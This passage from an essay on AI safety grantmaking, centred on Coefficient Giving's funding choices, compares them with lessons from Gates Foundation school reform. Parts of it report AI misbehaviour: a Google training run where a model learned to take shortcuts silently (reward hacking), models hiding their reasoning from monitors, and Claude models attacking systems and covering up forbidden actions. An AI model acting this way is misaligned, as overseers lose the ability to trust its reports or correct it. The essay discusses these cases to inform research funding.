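Coefficient Giving has been moving towards this approach. In January 2026 it closed its open request for proposals on AI governance so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves (Coefficient Giving, *Request for Proposals*). Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director, explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that many gaps had drawn no good applications. He would have preferred to keep the request open as well, but did not have the staff.

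In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began a public search for founders. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes a bounty for successful referrals and a network of talent scouts. Staff published a list of projects they wanted somebody to start, each endorsed by a grantmaker, but also invited other ideas. New teams can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop a plan, then up to $20 million to launch it. The largest grants can exceed $200 million. Shortly before the search began, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. This was its largest AI safety grant so far.

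EA Funds, a much smaller grantmaker, argues for keeping some money open to anyone, because a funder that starts with its own view of what should exist will miss projects it would never have thought to request. EA Funds was replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Resolution's grant was more than four times that $35 million. Open funding and funder-designed programs can complement each other if enough small funders survive to find people the large ones have missed, but the replacement fund started with only about $1 million.

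### Renewals and training

A funder also shapes a field by deciding which existing groups grow. In 2026, Coefficient Giving staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to evade control. That is well above the entire planned budget for the 2025 request. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, was expected to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it in the previous four years.

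Coefficient encourages groups like these to propose bigger plans, but applicants can take its suggestions more seriously than its staff intend. 80,000 Hours warns future grantmakers that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a grantmaker's passing thought because they mistake it for a condition of the grant.

Training programmes influence research more slowly, through the people who enter the field. Coefficient Giving has funded scholarships, BlueDot Impact's introductory courses, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot's courses have trained over 4,500 people, and MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. MATS mentors have a large say in which problems trainees learn to see as good ones, and some of these mentors are Coefficient's own grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, the tasks for these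 grantmakers' trainees include writing a section of a future request for proposals.

### Judgement and staff time

Grantmakers in global health can often estimate how much good a dollar will do. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They calculate what they can, such as the chance that a bill will pass. Much of the work is judging people, so they also talk to an applicant's former colleagues and to independent experts.

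Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Mendel's team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, or about $47 million in grants per investigator. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit to direct over $30 million in the first year and says that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

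Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. Replying to Muehlhauser, he named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that produces good grants.

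Muehlhauser answered that some of these groups want other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. He added that the new recruits would probably spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. So Coefficient is short of staff, partly because it chose to design projects itself.

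Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

### The dispute over informal assessment

Critics, including people whose groups failed to get funding, say this process is too informal. They want funders to publish scoring rules, score each application and explain the result. In their view, a grantmaker without written scores can easily mistake familiarity for quality. Most AI safety grantmakers learned the job within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and few have made grants anywhere else. Many used to be researchers, so the critics suspect that they favour research over political advocacy.

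Grantmakers reply that fixed targets invite people to game them. If a funder counts meetings with congressional staff, a group can arrange more meetings that achieve nothing. Grantmakers also think estimates of how much a project lowers the risk of catastrophe are too uncertain to be much use. The critics answer that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule a score if it explained why.

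Coefficient Giving publishes criteria for its governance grants, including the project's theory of change, the applicant's track record and judgement, the risks and the cost. But it applies them "holistically", without published weights. Most applicants rejected at the first stage get no feedback, so they don't learn where their proposals fell short.

Muehlhauser's defence is that Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has watched what became of them, and sees private information that outsiders do not. This experience should help it recognise capable people and well-run groups, but it is less useful for judging whether their work makes AI safer. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on Project Tailwind warns founders that they will have "limited feedback loops" and will be working towards a result that is nearly impossible to measure, and their funders face the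 same problems.

Scores would not solve that problem, since nobody knows the right weights. But they would let the funder check whether two grantmakers judge the same proposal alike, and they would give rejected applicants feedback they could use. For a funder that moves this much money, the extra staff time seems worth it, at least for large grants that are not urgent.

Other critics want grantmakers with more technical expertise. A commenter on Mendel's essay argued that most of Coefficient's grantmakers do not understand the hardest technical problems well enough to recognise promising work on them. He wanted Coefficient to hire someone who did, or to let experienced researchers give out some of its money. Hiring former grantmakers from ordinary foundations would not meet that objection, and hiring more specialists from the field would make Coefficient more insular. It would need both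 kinds of people, and it already struggles to fill its posts.

### Companies, governments and universities

No donor controls the field, because much of the research happens inside AI companies. These companies own the most capable models, so they decide which outside researchers can study those models closely. They also pay far more. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) that companies have hired away her staff for three or four times their pay. OpenAI began as a charity and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise more than donors could provide.

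Companies sometimes fund outside researchers too. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, runs a fund that issued its own requests for proposals and then gave over $5 million to 11 projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, also has funding from Coefficient.

Governments have taken up some of the work that philanthropists first funded. The UK AI Security Institute now does the kind of research Redwood pioneered, and evaluators check new models before release with Cybench, a test of hacking ability that Coefficient helped fund at Stanford. A government institute can choose its own questions, and researchers elsewhere then have a reason to work on the tests it uses.

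University researchers came to AI safety late. Until recently, most academics regarded work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Professors have salaries and students whether or not a foundation likes their ideas, so they are more independent than a non-profit that depends on grants. Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research, gave them another source of money with 27 grants totaling $10 million.

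Coefficient's share may also shrink as people grow rich from AI. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. If 2% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $740 million a year, almost three-quarters of what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026. The field would then depend less on one donor but more on money from the companies whose systems it studies. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba already leads the team that makes the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grants.

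## Which lessons apply to AI safety funders

The Gates Foundation's grants came to about 0.05 percent of what American schools spent. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, so its choices affect much more of its field, even though AI companies also fund a lot of research.

In *Philanthropy as Risk Capital*, Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela (2025) make the related argument that bold bets may stay isolated unless funders learn from them across the whole field. They base this on AI grants by the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Their evidence is an evaluation of one initiative, consultations with 29 outsiders and early experience with grants on generative AI, and it does not cover school reform. The verdicts below are inferences from the school programmes, not findings about AI safety grants.

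### How research differs from school reform

A school reformer needs most sites to improve. If only one city in ten does better, students in the other nine gain nothing, and each new city has to find its own principals and teachers. A researcher who discovers a reliable way to catch a deceptive AI model can publish it, and every company can use it at little extra cost, so one success in ten could justify funding all ten projects.

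That is true of finding a method, but much less true of getting companies to use it. One careless company could cause a disaster even if all the others had taken care to prevent it. A funder who wants every company to adopt a safeguard has no authority over any of them, just as the Gates Foundation had none over school districts. Grants for policy and adoption therefore resemble school reform more than research grants do.

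Researchers also choose to apply, whereas the Intensive Partnerships enrolled every teacher in a district, though researchers have less choice when one funder has most of the money. A new AI safety group is more like a start-up school than an existing school that has been converted, because its founders want to do the work and can pick their colleagues.

Unlike education, which has test scores and graduation rates, AI safety has no agreed measure of its final outcome. If the next ten years pass without a catastrophe, nobody will be able to work out how much a particular grant contributed. But researchers can measure smaller things, sometimes more cleanly than school evaluators could. For example, they can train a model to misbehave and see whether investigators find the fault. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni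 et al., 2026) reports a test like this of a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Automated investigators with the tool did better than those without it. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

Waiting for evidence may also do more harm in AI safety than in education. In a survey cited by Coefficient Giving, experts and forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, leading models had reached some of those abilities. An evaluation that took six years, like RAND's study of the Intensive Partnerships, would describe AI models that companies had replaced long before. But short deadlines also make mistakes more serious, because a field that spends three years on a bad idea may not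 have time to try another.

### Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving

A funder could accept the facts about the school programmes and still see nothing wrong with a record of mostly failures. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, argued for this view in 2016 and called it "hits-based giving".

He compared two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The second also prevents 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally good. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough.

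Karnofsky suspected that the best grants are often long shots. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such grant would make up for many failures. Philanthropists are well placed to take these risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. A funder looking for successes like these should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because someone has probably already funded an idea that has both.

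For this reason, research funders need not avoid projects that will probably fail, though a reader might draw the opposite lesson from the school programmes.

Karnofsky's historical examples are weaker support than they look, because people remember the successes. He acknowledged this in a footnote, and replied that the donors he named would have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists even before their famous gifts. But those donors could still have made many grants that failed.

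Hits-based giving also makes bad judgement hard to detect. If every grant has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 independent grants will all fail about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). The chance that every grant fails drops below 5 percent only at 29 grants. Until then, a funder with good judgement and bad luck looks much like one whose grants never had a chance. The Gates Foundation made three very large bets, on small schools, teacher ratings and school networks. At that rate, it would never collect enough results to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

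The current version of the doctrine, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Coefficient's staff suspect that their estimates are more often too high than too low, and treat this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. They forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. They also name disappointing bets, such as their grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malaria. Those grants have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives.

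Grantmakers can easily check a forecast that a group will publish a method or hire ten people, but they may never get a clear answer on whether the method made AI safer. By tracking forecasts, they therefore mostly learn to predict what a group will produce.

Karnofsky's essay also contains an argument against designed fields. He advised funders to back strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than pay unremarkable organisations to carry out plans that appeal to the funder. The Gates conversions of nearly 700 existing schools came close to what he warned against. Coefficient's list of starred research areas is also hard to reconcile with his advice. Its search for founders fits that advice better, because the founders can reshape the plans they are given.

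### Ten bets or one

Hits-based giving needs bets that can fail separately. If ten projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent.

If a funder's ten projects all depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one project succeeds is at most 10 percent. Adding more projects with the same assumption doesn't raise that limit.

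Most sets of grants fall between these extremes. In every row of this table, each project has a 10 percent chance of success overall, so the funder gets one success on average.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

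The rows have the same average, so a funder who looks only at the average will miss how they differ. In the last row, all ten projects succeed together one time in ten and all fail the rest of the time. This matters because ten solutions to the same problem are rarely worth ten times as much as one.

Suppose the funder in the 50 percent row moves five of the ten projects to a second, independent assumption that is equally likely to be true. The chance of at least one success rises from 45 to 56 percent. Even if the second assumption were only half as likely to be true as the first, the move would not lower that chance. Funders should therefore support some work based on theories they find less convincing than their favourite. The lesson to keep funding rival theories applies here, and it matters more in research than in schools because one success can be enough.

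Much current work assumes that a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem, shows what it is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If the trend continues, every project that relies on reading these notes will lose value at the same time. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could still work, so a funder who cares about monitoring has good reason to fund both approaches.

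A new donor gives the field a second opinion only by investigating independently. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations adds money to a theory that Coefficient already favours, though that money still helps protect a group from collapse if another donor leaves. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so another donor's dollar can also allow Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, to give roughly a dollar more.

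### Testing before scaling

Dozens of states adopted new systems for rating teachers before anyone had shown that these systems would help students. The lesson that funders should test an idea before adopting it widely applies only partly to AI safety, because a trial can take time that is worth more than the money it saves.

Suppose a programme costs $20 million and has a 30 percent chance of working. If it is launched now and works, its benefits are worth $100 million. A one-year pilot costs $2 million and shows for certain whether the programme works. Launching now gives an expected net benefit of 0.30 × 100 − 20 = $10 million. With a pilot, the funder pays the $20 million only if the programme works, but gets the benefits a year later.

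| Value lost through a year's delay | Launch now ($ million) | Pilot first ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 10 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 |

The pilot is the better choice unless the delay destroys more than 40 percent of the value. Real pilots produce less certain results, which lowers that threshold, and they use staff time, which Coefficient is short of.

Urgency is a good reason to skip a pilot when the work will soon be useless, such as testing a particular model before its release, but not when funding an institute that will need grants for ten years. Policy grants need more caution than research grants, because a badly run campaign can set back its own cause, as weak state laws set back teacher evaluation.

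### Measuring a danger and reducing it

The Intensive Partnerships built elaborate teacher ratings but hardly improved teaching. The lesson not to confuse measurement with improvement applies to AI safety funders, who could make the same mistake.

Coefficient Giving groups its AI grants under visibility, safeguards and capacity, and much of the visibility work consists of tests. For example, it helped fund LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check models for biological risks before release. Such a test makes people safer only if somebody acts on the score, perhaps by delaying the model or restricting who can use it. Similarly, Washington's teacher ratings worked because officials dismissed and rewarded teachers according to the results.

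New tests can still be very valuable because they can reveal problems that nobody could otherwise act on. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not exist yet. A model with that ability might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

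Before paying for a test, a funder can ask who will act differently if a model scores badly. If the answer is a company's release team or a government institute, the funder can ask them whether they would use the results. If the funder can't name anyone, the grant may still be good basic research, but the funder should not count it as a safeguard.

### Gaming and Google's training run

Teachers' ratings rose in the Intensive Partnerships, but the evaluators found no matching improvement in teaching. AI safety funders have even more reason to expect gaming, because training changes a model in whatever way raises its score.

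AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might, for example, alter the test that checks its program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and produced no model that Google released. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

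| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown, although anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46.

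Google also had a rough comparison group, a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the penalized model stopped mentioning them. The size of the effect could differ in other models.

Google's researchers discovered the problem because they also checked the solutions, which showed what the model had done as well as what it had written. RAND's evaluators had caught the inflated teacher ratings similarly, by using a separate measure.

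Funders can put the same pressure on the people they fund. If groups that admit a project is failing lose their grants while vague groups get renewals, others will learn to stay vague. Funders already struggle to get bad news across to grantees. According to 80,000 Hours, several grantmakers had tried to tell a grantee that the work was going badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the money stopped.

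### Quitting too early and Anthropic's change of priorities

The Gates Foundation turned away from small high schools years before the lottery studies found that these schools raised graduation rates in New York. Anthropic's decision about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, raises a similar worry.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand models completely, by breaking a network into understandable parts and showing how the parts work together to produce behaviour. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company had urgent uses for partial ones. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

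The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, is one of the newer methods. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second reconstructs the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for how closely the reconstruction matches the original numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

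The training does not reward a description for being true, so the accuracy of the recovered numbers is itself a proxy for the description's truth. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic's team does not yet think such tools are reliable enough to be its main defence.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some reason to think that researchers are giving up on the original aim too soon. Many had stopped studying individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, because some seemed to do unrelated jobs. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. In the image model where researchers first studied the problem, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. He found that 99 to 100 percent of them did after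 ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and someone who understands each neuron may still be unable to explain what a whole network does. But if he is right, the original aim became more realistic just as two of the largest AI companies moved away from it. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

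Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than the Gates Foundation's exit from small schools. Anthropic's team had spent years on the original aim, knew how hard it was, and is still working on interpretability. Goodfire is still pursuing the approach that the larger companies have moved away from, so the field has not lost it.

A company that releases new models every few months has good reason to want results within 18 months. A philanthropist does not have to follow that schedule and could fund a small group that still aims for a complete account. This makes sense only as a modest part of the budget, since the work might be finished too late to help.

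The lesson not to quit early therefore holds in part. As with school programmes, the case for waiting is stronger if supporters say in advance what they expect to achieve, and when. For instance, researchers who share Cammarata's view could commit to using only their knowledge of a large model's neurons to predict how it will behave in situations they have not yet examined.

### Independent evaluation when everyone knows the funder

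Because the Gates Foundation paid outsiders to study small schools, it learned that it had been partly wrong about them. The lesson to fund independent evaluation also applies to AI safety, but it will be harder to follow. Most people who understand the research well enough to judge it work for an AI company, have a grant from Coefficient, or might want one.

A lottery would avoid part of this problem. 80,000 Hours notes that one request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Suppose staff fund the best 50, cannot rank the next 60, and have money for only 30 of them. They could award those 30 grants by lottery. Two years later, reviewers who did not know which applicants had won could judge the work of the winners and the losers.

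With 30 applicants in each group, the difference in success rates would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Combining four such rounds would cut it to about 13 points, so only a large effect would be detectable. Some applicants who were not funded would find money elsewhere, and the result would not show whether the research made AI safer. But a funder would learn whether its grants to borderline applicants lead to good work that would not have happened otherwise, which grantmakers now have to guess.

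Lotteries are no use for a single grant of $100 million. Instead, before deciding, a funder could pay two or three sceptics to write the case against the grant, for a fixed fee regardless of what they conclude. A critic who hopes for a grant later would still not be fully independent, so at least one should come from outside the field.

### Practices and what they cost

The lessons that hold lead to a handful of practices. None of them requires a measure of how much safer AI has become.

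| Practice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Record the main assumption behind each large grant and limit the share of the budget that rests on any one | Some money goes to projects that staff think are second best |
| Give several people with different views their own budgets | Some overlap, and some grants that the main staff would have refused |
| Before a large grant starts, write down what results to expect and by when | Some staff time; grantees may aim for the written target and neglect the rest |
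| For each test, keep a second measure that nobody is trained or paid to improve | More testing, and less openness about how the funder judges results |
| Pay several months' salaries to a group that reports early that its project has failed | Money for work that has ended |
| Draw lots among borderline applications | Staff have to follow up the losers as well as the winners |
| Spend 1 percent of the budget on outside evaluation | About $10 million a year for Coefficient, and the time of researchers who are in short supply |
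| Set aside a small sum for approaches that the large AI companies drop | The companies will often have been right to drop them |

The easiest first step is to record assumptions and expected results. Noticing the assumptions that everybody shares is harder. For example, ten projects on different subjects may all depend on AI companies letting outsiders study their models. A reviewer who dislikes the whole portfolio is more likely to spot this than the person who put it together.

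Capping the share of the budget that relies on any one assumption does the most harm when the funder's favourite theory is correct. Under a 40 percent cap, most of the money would then have gone to other things. Coefficient could set a stricter cap for new institutes than for small exploratory grants, because institutes are harder to shut down.

Separate budgets ease Coefficient's shortage of staff. Karnofsky wanted few people involved in each decision because compromise tends to filter out unusual ideas. Ten people who each control $5 million can all back something unusual, while a committee of ten with $50 million will tend to choose what most members can accept. But if all ten come from the same training programmes and take advice from the same colleagues, their choices will still be similar, so the funder has to look for people who disagree with it.

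Payments for early failure could attract groups that never meant to finish. A funder can reduce that risk by paying only groups that publish what they tried and what went wrong, which also saves other researchers from repeating the same mistakes. Six months' pay for a team of five earning $150,000 a year each would cost $375,000, much less than funding another two years of a project its own staff no longer believe in.

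Grants that aim to change laws, or to get every company to adopt a method, need the same stricter habits as school reform. A funder could first help two or three willing companies use the method under ordinary working conditions and pay someone else to check whether it still catches bad behaviour. This trial might delay a wider campaign by six months or a year, but it would show whether ordinary staff can make the method work. The Gates Foundation learned this about teacher ratings only after it had committed to seven school systems.
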